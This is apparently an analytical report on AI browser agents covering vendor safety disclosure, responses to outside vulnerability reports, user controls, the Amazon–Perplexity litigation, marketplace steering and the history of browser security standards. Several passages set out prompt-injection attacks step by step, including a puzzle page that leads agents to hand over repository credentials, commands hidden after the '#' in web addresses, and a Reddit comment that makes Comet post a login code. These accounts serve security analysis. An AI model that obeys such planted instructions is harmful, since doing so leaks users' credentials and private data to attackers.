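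Some evidence on ordinary browser security fits the idea that established firms can afford defences that newcomers lack. The security company LayerX tested several browsers against 103 real phishing attacks. According to iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser*, Edge stopped 53% of them and Chrome 47%, while OpenAI's Atlas let 97% through. Atlas was very new, so its age may explain the result as much as its size does. Chrome has about ten times as many users as Edge but did no better, so any advantage may come more from the size of the company than from the browser's market share.

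### What vendors published as they shipped

If racing reduces precautions, we would expect the first firms to ship to have been the least careful. The public record is a poor measure of how careful they were, but it shows what each firm was willing to tell users.

| Agent | Release | Safety material |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 9 July 2025 for some users, 2 October for everyone | By the end of 2025, a bug bounty and research on prompt injection, but no published test results for Comet |
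| Atlas | 21 October 2025 | A list of limits and a warning, with a link to an earlier product's system card |
| Auto browse in Chrome | 28 January 2026 | A detailed security design, published seven weeks earlier, without attack success rates |

At first, only subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list could use Comet, according to PPC Land. A small first release limits the damage from any flaws, though high prices and long waiting lists can also be good marketing.

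When OpenAI launched Atlas, it said it had spent thousands of hours attacking its own agent, and referred readers to a system card, a developer's account of a product's risks and tests. That card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dates from July and covers an agent that worked in a remote browser. Atlas posed risks that the earlier agent did not, because it ran on the user's own computer, next to accounts that were already logged in. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post lacked detail. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, gave a much fuller account on social media a day after the launch. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated system that searched for attacks so that the company could patch them.

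Google shipped last of the three and explained its design before users could try the agent. This fits the idea that dominance relieves the pressure to hurry, since few people were likely to abandon Chrome over a delay of a few months. But Google has not said that it waited for safety reasons. It could also learn from work by others. Parker credits a published design that pairs two language models and a Google DeepMind project called CaMeL as sources for the model that checks the agent's actions. Three launches by three very different companies are too few to separate the effect of market position from the advantage of going last.

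Publishing more does not prove that a product is safer. OpenAI gave users more information at launch than Perplexity, which had paid for an outside audit but not made it public. When Wang and colleagues later tested the two companies' browsers, the browsers leaked private data at about the same rate.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison, covering 30 AI agents. The researchers collected public information on 45 questions about each agent, eight of them on safety. They then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers made substantive comments.

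No information was found on the safety questions in 135 of 240 cases. For the five browser agents, 60% of the answers were missing, compared with 66% for agents sold to businesses and 44% for those built into chat programs. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

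OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported the most about safety. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety questions, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the agent company Manus each had an answer to only one. This fits the prediction that larger firms invest more, but size doesn't fully explain the results, because the business category, which had the most gaps, includes products from IBM, SAP and Salesforce. The leaders all develop advanced AI models and may have learned to publish safety reports for those models, under pressure from governments and researchers, before they sold any agents.

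The pattern also doesn't show an effect of owning the agent layer. Anthropic reached the top of the list without a browser, and OpenAI's browser had few users compared with Chrome. The survey ended on 31 December 2025, four weeks before Google released auto browse, so it can't show whether Google became more or less open once it had an agent in Chrome.

Staufer and colleagues' *AI Agent Index* measures how much firms disclose about safety, not how careful they are. Its entry for Comet lists "None found" under outside testing, even though Trail of Bits had tested the browser months earlier. The entry accurately described the public record at the time. A firm can test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long report on the wrong risks. The large AI companies' system cards focus on risks such as catastrophic misuse of the underlying model, which reveal little about whether an agent will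 copy a password into a web form.

### How vendors answered outside reports

Reports from outsiders are a better test of conduct, because a vendor has to decide what to do about a specific flaw. In June 2026 LayerX published an attack called BioShocking, named after a video game whose main character obeys commands without knowing why. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once an agent accepted that normal rules did not apply, the puzzle told it to copy text from another page. The link led to a private code repository, where the agent copied login credentials and handed them over to win the game.

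All six products that LayerX tested fell for it. Underhill (2026), in *BioShocking AI*, repeated the company's account of how each vendor had responded.

| Product | LayerX reported the flaw on | Status according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
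| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

No vendor appears to have announced a later fix. Atlas, the only product with a working fix, shut down in August. In May, the Free Press Journal cited LayerX as saying that a security update to Anthropic's extension was incomplete, though that may concern a different flaw.

The three vendors that never replied are small, as one would expect from the worked example if the defence is expensive, but fixed costs can't explain their silence because answering an email costs almost nothing. The comparison is also uneven because Anthropic had three months less than the others to find a remedy. The statuses come from LayerX alone, which sells browser security and benefits from attention to these flaws. LayerX did not list Chrome's own agent among the six, so its results can't be used to rank Google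 against the others.

An earlier report by the security company Cato Networks did cover Gemini in Chrome. It describes an attack called HashJack, in which an attacker adds instructions to a web address after the # sign. The browser doesn't send that part of the address to the website, so neither the site's owner nor a company's network filters can see it, but an AI assistant may read it. According to Particle.news' *‘HashJack’ Exposes AI Browser Weakness as Microsoft and Perplexity Patch, Google Declines*, Microsoft fixed Copilot in Edge on 27 October 2025 and Perplexity finished its fix for Comet on 18 November. Google rated the problem low severity and declined to fix it, classing it as intended behaviour. Atlas and Anthropic's extension resisted the attack.

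Here Google, the dominant browser maker, did less than a small competitor, as one might expect of a firm whose users rarely leave. But Gemini in Chrome could not yet click or type for users, so the same trick could do less damage there than in Comet, and Google may have judged the risk correctly. Knowing whether Google reconsidered after launching auto browse would tell us more, but it does not seem to have said.

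Perplexity's record is the longest but inconsistent. On 25 July 2025, two employees of Brave, a rival browser maker, reported that a comment on Reddit could make Perplexity's browser, Comet, fetch a login code from the user's email and post it publicly. Perplexity released a fix within two days, but Chaikin and Sahib found the next day that it was incomplete (*Agentic Browser Security*). The flaw appeared to be gone on 13 August, so Brave published the details a week later, then discovered that similar attacks still worked.

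That October, the security company ActiveFence reported that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. According to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), Perplexity raised its rating of the flaw's severity only after the first disclosure. Perplexity rejected another report, from the security company SquareX, as "entirely false", saying that the attack required a person to turn on developer mode and do the work by hand (TechRadar, *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*).

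One company at least partly fixed the flaws in two reports, took a third report more seriously after disclosure, disputed a fourth and, by LayerX's account, ignored a fifth. Its size and market position hardly changed over those few months, so much of the difference must come from the nature of the flaw, the publicity and perhaps the employee who read the report. A single response is therefore weak evidence about any vendor.

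The Brave report also shows that rivals can give buyers information about a product's flaws that they couldn't get for themselves, which the theory of lemons leaves out. Chaikin and Sahib found the flaw while comparing Comet with the agent they were building for Brave. Rivals have the skill to test one another's products and a commercial reason to publish what they find. They also have a reason to exaggerate, but in this case Perplexity confirmed the flaw by trying to fix it. If one agent drove the others out of the market, fewer people would have a motive to look for flaws.

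### Whether buyers reward safety

Consumers have given little sign that safety affects which browser they choose. Perplexity said that millions of people joined the waiting list for Comet between July and October 2025, a period that included Brave's disclosure of a security flaw in the browser. The list might have grown faster without the bad publicity, and most of the people who joined probably never heard about the flaw.

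Corporate customers are better able to reward safety than individual users, because they employ people to assess it and can keep a product off thousands of computers. Vendors have prepared for cautious customers. OpenAI kept Atlas off for its Enterprise customers unless an administrator enabled it. Google lets Workspace administrators turn Gemini in Chrome on or off for the whole organisation or particular groups (Google, 2026). Google Cloud promotes Chrome to businesses as one of the "safest places for employees and agents to collaborate".

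A United Nations University article on Comet warns that hidden instructions could interfere with online banking and that fixes have left deeper risks in place. Underhill advises security teams to keep AI browsers away from sensitive systems and limit their use on privileged accounts.

These controls suggest that vendors expect business customers to care about the risk. They don't show how many companies restrict AI browsers, or whether a safer agent wins more contracts. Administrators may switch an agent off for other reasons, such as privacy law, cost or a dislike of new software.

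The AI Agent Index offers indirect evidence of what business buyers ask for. It found documented compliance with a recognised standard, such as SOC 2 for data security or the EU's privacy rules, for 25 of the 30 agents, but published results from the developer's own safety tests for only five. Comet had three compliance claims and no published test results. Purchasing departments can check compliance documents, so this pattern is what one would expect if buyers reward the safety they can verify, though law or habit may explain it as well as demand does.

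A company that approves only AI browser agents that pass a specified test gives vendors a reason to be safer than their rivals. Blocking every AI browser protects the company but gives vendors no such reason. In the worked example, an entrant that could win 500,000 extra users by passing the test, at $20 each, would gain $10 million. That would not cover the $50 million cost of building a defence, but it would cover the $1 million cost of adopting one that another firm had built.

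## How much control does the user keep when the agent comes with the browser?

Chrome users can switch Google's agent off, but they can't remove it or give a competitor's agent the same place in the browser. They have to approve purchases, but they don't see the options the agent passed over. A year of litigation between Amazon and Perplexity has not settled whether users may send an agent to a website whose owner objects.

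User control means being able to turn the agent off or remove it, choose another with equal access, limit the sites and data it sees, approve its actions, read a record of what it did, and take its memory elsewhere.

### Turning the agent off

To turn off Gemini in Chrome, a user opens the "AI innovations" menu in settings and switches off everything on the Gemini page. According to Chrome Story's *How to Turn Off Gemini in Chrome (Side Panel and Page Sharing)* (2026), this hides the button, disables the keyboard shortcut and stops Gemini from reading pages, but users cannot uninstall Gemini because it is part of Chrome. Microsoft similarly left Internet Explorer's code on the computer under the 2002 settlement.

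Users can also keep the assistant but limit what it can do. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* lists four permissions: precise location, the microphone, sharing the current tab by default, and letting Gemini browse for the user. Switching off the last one disables auto browse. Google also caps auto browse at 20 requests a day for AI Pro subscribers and 200 for AI Ultra, and bars anyone under 18 from using it.

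None of the four permissions lets a user name a site that the agent must avoid. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* describes policies that let company administrators allow or block auto browse by web address, though auto browse was still closed to company-managed accounts when Google documented the policies. A home user who wants to keep the agent out of their bank account can refuse to let it sign in, but otherwise depends on Chrome's own list of sensitive sites.

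Other vendors have drawn the lines differently. Their products change often, so the table gives dates where a control may have changed since.

| Agent | Turning it off or removing it | A limit on what it sees or does | Before the user changes anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Off in settings, but no uninstalling | Needs authorisation to use saved passwords | The button appears once Google's rollout reaches the user |
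| Copilot in Edge | Users can switch off Copilot Mode, its AI browsing mode | Few on reading: it could read every open tab in early 2026 | Copilot Mode was off at its July 2025 launch |
| Firefox's AI features | One switch blocks them all, including future ones (February 2026) | The sidebar chatbot gets the current page when the user clicks a button | AI features are allowed, but users pick their own chatbot |
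| Brave's agent | Users need not enable it | Works in a separate profile, without the user's usual logins (December 2025) | Off in the first test version |
| Comet's assistant | Optional, so users can leave it idle | Sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers while it works | Comes with the browser and waits for a request |
| Claude in Chrome | Users can uninstall the extension | Users grant or withdraw access site by site | Absent until the user installs it |

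Firefox's switch is the broadest. Mozilla added it in Firefox 148, with separate settings for features such as translation and the chatbot, so people can block everything and then allow the one feature they want. The switch also covers AI features that Mozilla has not released yet. A Chrome user who turns off the current Gemini settings has no assurance that AI features Google adds later will also be off.

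The vendor chooses the default position of each switch. Allcott and colleagues estimated that about a third of people never pay attention to their choice of search engine. If settings for agents work the same way, a large minority of users will keep the defaults. Google has been cautious about passwords, but it adds the Gemini button without users asking for it. Mozilla leaves its switch for blocking AI features off by default, so Firefox users who never check their settings also get those features.

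### A built-in agent and an agent supplied as an extension

Chrome users who prefer Anthropic's agent can install it as an extension, a small program that adds features to the browser, and remove it in a few clicks. They can therefore remove a competitor's agent more easily than Google's, but they are much less able to give the two equal standing in the browser.

With the user's consent, an extension can read and change web pages, and the user can restrict it to certain sites or to moments when they click its icon. It can't work on Chrome's own settings pages or get the passwords saved in Google Password Manager through any API. Gemini is built into the browser's frame and can sign in with those passwords once the user agrees. Unit 42's attack exploited this difference by using a malicious extension to take over the Gemini panel and gain powers the extension did not otherwise have.

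There are good reasons to limit extensions, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner's caution about Claude in Chrome suggests. Treating extensions and Gemini equally would give Gemini's powers to any extension whose developer called it an agent, including malicious ones.

But Google also decides when the rules for extensions change. Ad blockers used to examine each request a page made and decide with their own code whether to block it. Google replaced this with a system in which an extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and said the change would improve privacy, security and speed. In 2024 and 2025 it disabled extensions built for the old system, including uBlock Origin, one of the most popular ad blockers. Its developer offers Chrome users a reduced version, while Firefox still runs the original.

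Critics doubted Google's reasons because it earns most of its money from advertising, but the privacy argument was partly true, since an extension that sees every request can record a person's whole browsing history. A similar change to how extensions click and type could weaken every competing agent in Chrome overnight, without users changing any settings, and Google would probably have a respectable reason again. The 2025 search judgment would give the competitors no clear right to equal access.

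Users who switch agents also cannot take all their data and settings with them. They can export bookmarks and passwords in files that nearly every browser can read, but no format is as widely accepted for an agent's memory of its user. The permissions a user has granted site by site do not transfer at all.

### What an approval prompt can prevent

Auto browse requires the user to press the shop's own buy button to complete a purchase, 9to5Google reported. The user can also choose "Take over task" at any time. Requiring the shop's button is better than showing an "Allow" button beside the agent's own summary, because the user sees the shop's total, the size and the delivery address at the checkout and can more easily catch a mistake in the agent's account of the order.

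The rule works only if Chrome recognises the step as a purchase and the user reads the page. Research on browser warnings suggests that many users won't. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, and Firefox users clicked through 33%. Both groups clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing.

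In a 2012 study of Android users by Felt and other researchers, only 17% paid attention to an app's permission requests during installation, and 3% of those surveyed could correctly answer three questions about what such permissions meant.

So people do not ignore every prompt. The gap between Chrome and Firefox suggests that design affects whether they heed a warning, and experience probably does too. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, but malware warnings seldom were. Approval prompts from agents look more like certificate warnings. Someone who gives an agent two errands a day, with three prompts each, will see about 2,200 prompts a year. Nearly all of them will be harmless, so the user may have approved a thousand before a malicious one appears.

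Users may approve prompts without reading them, which is an argument for limiting prompts to money, passwords and messages and covering everything else with firm rules. It also makes a vendor's count of approvals a poor measure of consent. An approval shifts some of the blame to the user, so vendors have a reason to ask even when they expect nobody to read the question.

Chrome's side panel shows each step as the agent takes it, so a user who watches can follow a shopping task from shop to shop. But most people delegate a task so that they don't have to watch it. The list of steps also leaves out any shops that the agent never opened.

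### Amazon's objection to Comet

The user's approval determines what the agent may do on their behalf, but a website's owner may still object, as Amazon did when Perplexity's browser began shopping on its site.

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. As Judge Milan Smith (2026) describes it in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on how to proceed. A browser normally identifies itself to a site with a short piece of text called a "user-agent string". Perplexity chose not to use a string that would disclose the agent and so let Amazon block it.

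Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that his company's AI products could not enter its shop. Amazon alleges in its complaint, as reported by PPC Land, that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) to stop using its agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites.

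Perplexity replied in a blog post, "Bullying is not innovation", arguing that an agent acting for a user inherits the user's permissions (Search Engine Journal). It also accused Amazon of caring more about showing people adverts and sponsored results than about making shopping easier (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Amazon compared Comet with food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision on whether to take part. The comparison only partly fits, because a delivery app is a business that takes orders from the public, while Comet logs in to an account its user already has. Comet is closer to a personal assistant who phones the restaurant. But an assistant used by millions of people and run on one company's servers can affect a shop in ways that one person's assistant can't.

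### Who enters the shop, the user or Perplexity?

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case is pending. She had called the decision close, but she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the user's permission made no difference to the outcome. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction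 Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained. She delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the injunction on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

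On 4 August three appeal judges cancelled the injunction. Their reasoning, set out in an opinion by Smith, depended on the meaning of "access". The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and software is not a person, so the judges asked whether Perplexity used its assistant to access Amazon's computers, and held that it probably did not. The user's browser requests a page, Amazon sends the page to the user's computer, and a screenshot goes to Perplexity only after that. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The user therefore accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

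Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook beat Power Ventures, a company that caused messages to go out through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The judges said the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. Perplexity relied on a case about a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook users saw, but the judges thought this didn't fit well either, because Comet's assistant does more than record.

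Two other points weakened Amazon's case. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so judges resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favor, and Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary Comet users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Its expert's examples of security risks included only one shopping site, which was not Amazon, and Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks. This finding concerned the evidence in one case, so it is no reason to discount the leaks that Wang and colleagues measured in Comet elsewhere.

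The judges ruled that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so they did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. They also left open other legal claims, such as torts, and cases in which a company has more control over its agent. They noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

The reasoning also favours agents that work in a browser on the user's machine. If an agent works in a remote browser, the vendor's own computers contact the shop, and the vendor would find it harder to say that only the user had accessed the site. Chrome's auto browse resembles Comet here, since according to 9to5Google it acts on the user's device, with a model in the cloud.

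### Amazon turns to its terms of service

Amazon challenged the decision, but the Ninth Circuit left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, on 20 September, after Meta refused to leave Amazon out of the product. A pop-up told users that access by an unauthorized agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

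Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and that it seemed to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. That accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on a particular account of how Comet and Perplexity's servers work, and the judges expressly said that different facts could lead to a different result. The dispute is now back in the district court.

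Contract law shifts some of the risk from the vendor to the user. Amazon's conditions bind its customers, so a customer who sends an agent to the site could be the one in breach, and might lose an account with years of order history. The user could then authorize the agent to do only what the shop's terms allow.

Shops can also refuse some agents more easily than others. A shop can block Comet and lose few customers. Blocking the agent in Chrome could become expensive if a large share of shoppers came to use it, and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol gives shops an approved way to deal with agents instead. A seemingly neutral right to refuse agents could therefore protect the largest one. Disclosure has a similar drawback, because a vendor that identifies its agent honestly makes it easier to block, while one that hides its agent may keep its users happy for longer.

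### When the marketplace steers the agent

Both sides of the Amazon case said they were protecting shoppers, and both had something to gain. Amazon sells advertising in its shop and launched its own agents in 2025. It complained that outside agents might not choose the best price or product. Some evidence now suggests that agents can choose badly, though much of the problem comes from how marketplaces present their goods.

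Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market with one marketplace, six sellers and one shopping agent. The agent scores each product as

U = α × quality − β × price + B

and is more likely to buy products with a higher U. B stands for the agent's biases, such as a preference for products near the top of the list or with a "best seller" badge. Affonso set these biases to match experiments on real language models. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4 picked from the top half of a product list 77% of the time.

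The marketplace decides how much to weight quality against seller payments when ranking products, and whether to add badges and decoys. Sellers decide how much to pay for a good position and how heavily to embellish their descriptions. Neither has information about the biases, and both repeat whatever earns more over 20,000 rounds. Affonso ran the simulation 100 times. The consumer's benefit is the product's quality minus its price.

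| Who adapts to the agent | Average benefit to the consumer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Marketplace only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The combined loss is more than twice the 17.4% it would be if the two effects were independent, because the marketplace's ranking determines whether sellers' tricks help or hurt. When the marketplace ranks by quality, the better sellers have higher margins and can afford the most persuasive descriptions, which steer the agent towards good products. When it ranks by payment alone, sellers of poor products can buy the top positions, where their descriptions have the most effect. The marketplace and the sellers never communicate, so a competition authority would find no agreement between them.

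The simulation shows that a marketplace can profit from an agent's weaknesses without anyone intending it to. The 37.1% figure is not a forecast for any real shop, because the simulated agent is a formula that never learns, and the loss disappears if Affonso removes the agent's biases.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested real models in nine imitation marketplaces, where each request had exactly one best product. One version used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, late-appearing charges and claims of scarcity, to steer agents toward other products. The other version had the same goods and prices but no steering. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with it.

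Sponsored placement did the most damage of any single technique. In one test, researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. In a shop with more than 2,000 products per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product in 90% of runs without steering. With steering, it failed to find the best product in any of 50 runs, stopping each time at the first of 88 pages of results.

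These tests were harsh, because the steering never favoured the best product and all eight techniques ran at once. Real shoppers also rarely have a single best option. Even so, a user offered one of the inferior products would have had little reason to refuse it at checkout, because it met the stated requirements and the better one was on a page that neither the user nor the agent had opened.

### When the agent's owner also sells advertising

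In both studies, the agent works for the user and the marketplace interferes. An agent's owner could interfere more than a marketplace can, because it controls the agent's instructions, its training and the order in which it opens shops. The owner could add a term to Affonso's formula for what it earns from each sale. A user with a $40 limit might then be shown a $39 shirt from an advertiser, press the buy button and never learn of a better one for $36.

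Google sells adverts to the shops its agent visits, so it has a motive to favour shops that advertise. Neither study tested Google's agent for favouritism. An obvious bias would be risky for Google, because competitors and regulators could give several agents the same request and compare the baskets.

Failure to protect an agent from steering would be much harder to detect than deliberate favouritism. In the ordinary imitation shop, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success against steering from 51.7% to 90.0%. In the large one, Li and colleagues raised it from zero to 80% by making the agent pin down the user's request before browsing and check its decision before buying. Extra searching uses computing power and takes the agent past the sponsored results. A company that sells those results would pay for the search and might also lose advertising income, so it could leave its agent easy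 to sway without ever instructing it to favour anyone.

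## When do safety practices become shared standards, and when do they stay selling points?

Browser makers have usually adopted a shared safety practice when software could easily check compliance and some company could shut out anyone who failed. Encryption and the rules for website certificates spread that way. Privacy signals failed because a browser could not tell whether a website honoured them. Blocking trackers remained a selling point for Chrome's rivals because it threatened Google's advertising income. AI companies now share several protocols for agents, but these mostly help agents connect to websites and tools. Each vendor still has its own defences against hidden instructions, and there is no common test that would justify refusing an unsafe agent.

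### How web encryption became common property

In 1995 Netscape introduced SSL, a protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Netscape developed it because it sold server software to online shops, and shoppers were reluctant to send card numbers over a network where others could read them. Microsoft responded with a competing protocol called PCT. A browser and a server can encrypt a connection only if they support the same protocol, so the dispute threatened the online shopping both companies wanted.

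They settled it through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Tim Dierks, who edited the new standard, later recalled that the group made some changes to SSL and renamed it so that the IETF would not appear to be rubber-stamping Netscape's protocol. The IETF published the result, TLS, in January 1999, two months after AOL had agreed to buy Netscape.

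Online shops that wanted encryption adopted TLS without being forced to, but most sites went without it for years because they would have had to pay for a certificate, which confirms that an encryption key belongs to a particular site. In 2015 a non-profit organisation, Let's Encrypt, began issuing certificates for free, and in 2018 Chrome began labelling every unencrypted site "Not secure".

The companies that issue website certificates can endanger one another's customers, because a browser trusts dozens of them and any one can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder used the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar to create fake certificates for Google, and someone used one to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks.

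The CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, adopted its baseline requirements that year. The Forum cannot punish anyone, but a browser maker can stop accepting an authority's certificates. In 2019 most of the authorities voted against cutting the maximum life of a certificate from about 27 months to 13. Apple then announced that Safari would reject longer ones anyway. The authorities complied, since few shops would buy a certificate that didn't work on iPhones. Safari had less than a fifth of the market, so a company can enforce a rule without being dominant if it has more users than the other side is willing to lose.

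Google used the same power for Certificate Transparency, a system its engineers designed after the DigiNotar attack. Authorities record each certificate in public logs, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google found one for its own domain that Symantec, then a large authority, had issued without permission. The logs are much less useful if authorities can leave certificates out, so Chrome began requiring proof of logging for all certificates issued after April 2018. Apple followed that October. Firefox did not enforce the rule until 2025, but its users had benefited for years because hardly any authority would sell a certificate that failed in Chrome.

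### A blocklist that rivals share

Google also compiles Safe Browsing, a list of phishing and malware sites, and lets other browser makers, including those of Firefox and Safari, use it for free. The browser stores shortened codes for the listed addresses and requests more detail only when a page matches one, so it doesn't report every page the user visits.

Google pays most of the cost of the list, but it already scans the web for its search engine, and it earns more when people feel safe online. Its rivals get a defence that they could not build as cheaply. This is a real version of the invented example in which an entrant adopts a large firm's defence for a fraction of what it cost to build. The drawback is that the rivals depend on Google, whose mistakes can turn visitors away from a harmless site in three browsers at once. Microsoft maintains its own list for Edge.

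### Two privacy signals that websites could ignore

In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for web pages and browsers, recommended a privacy system called P3P. A website described its use of personal data in a code that a browser could compare with the user's preferences. Internet Explorer 6, which had about 90% of the market, enforced P3P by blocking some cookies from sites without an acceptable policy.

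But Internet Explorer could check only a site's P3P code, not what the site did with the data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined the policies of 33,139 websites in 2010 and found errors in 11,176 of them. Many sites had apparently copied a policy that got their cookies past the browser. Google sent a sentence saying "this is not a P3P policy", and Internet Explorer still accepted its cookies. Microsoft's market power had led many sites to send false policies rather than protect privacy.

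From 2011, browsers could send websites a Do Not Track signal, a one-line request not to track the user. Browser makers could add it with little effort, but advertising companies stood to lose income by honoring it, and nobody could force them to comply. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default, advertisers argued that it no longer expressed a user's choice. The W3C closed its Do Not Track working group in 2019.

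A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better in California because state law requires many businesses to honour it. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a case that was partly about its failure to honour the signal. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer such a signal. Regulators can therefore enforce the signal where browser makers cannot, although they still have to find out who is ignoring it.

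### Tracking protection as a selling point

Safari began limiting trackers in 2017, Firefox did so by default in 2019, and Brave has blocked them since its launch. None of the three needed websites to cooperate, because the browser did the blocking. This hurt advertising companies and gave users privacy that Chrome did not offer by default.

Google announced in 2020 that within two years Chrome would phase out third-party cookies, which let companies follow people from one site to another. It postponed the change several times and abandoned it in 2024. Google's advertising income is an obvious reason for the delay. Another is that a privacy measure in a dominant browser can weaken the owner's competitors. Britain's competition authority, which had been supervising the plan since 2022, feared that removing the cookies would hurt other advertising firms more than Google, which has plenty of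 data of its own.

| Practice | Who bore most of the cost | Who gained | Who could enforce it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL and TLS | Netscape, then websites | Shops and their customers | Browsers and servers, by refusing to connect | Shared standard |
| Certificate rules | Certificate authorities | Users of every encrypted site | Browser makers | Shared standard |
| Certificate Transparency | Google, other log operators and authorities | Site owners and users of all browsers | Chrome, then Safari | Shared standard |
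| Safe Browsing | Google | Users of Chrome, Firefox and Safari | Each browser, by warning users | Shared service under Google's control |
| P3P | Websites | Few people in practice | Internet Explorer, but it couldn't detect false policies | Abandoned |
| Do Not Track | Advertising companies, if they obeyed | Few people in practice | Nobody | Abandoned |
| Tracking protection | Advertising companies | Users of Safari, Firefox and Brave | Each browser, for its own users | Selling point |

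The practices that spread had four conditions in their favour:

- One firm's carelessness harmed people who were not its customers.
- Software could test compliance cheaply.
- Some party could refuse those who failed, or adoption was so cheap that nobody needed to.
- The practice did not threaten the leading firm's revenue.

P3P had no test of whether policies were true. Do Not Track had neither a test nor an enforcer. Tracking protection had both, but it conflicted with Google's revenue. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, and other conditions could probably be found that fit them. The pattern is still a reasonable way to judge which agent practices are likely to spread.

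### The Model Context Protocol and its foundation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a common way to use outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's database. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents in their index supported it. MCP spread for much the same reason as TLS. Each company that adopts it can connect to every other company that has.

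In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* that the protocol would remain neutral, and it left the existing maintainers in charge. The new foundation had 305 members by October 2026, and Mozilla and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were among the latest to join, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

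*Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the foundation now maintains ten projects, up from three at its launch. Among them are Open Responses, from OpenAI, which lets developers move software from one AI provider to another without major changes, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange information and tasks. Both could make it easier to use competing products side by side, but neither makes an individual agent more resistant to hidden instructions.

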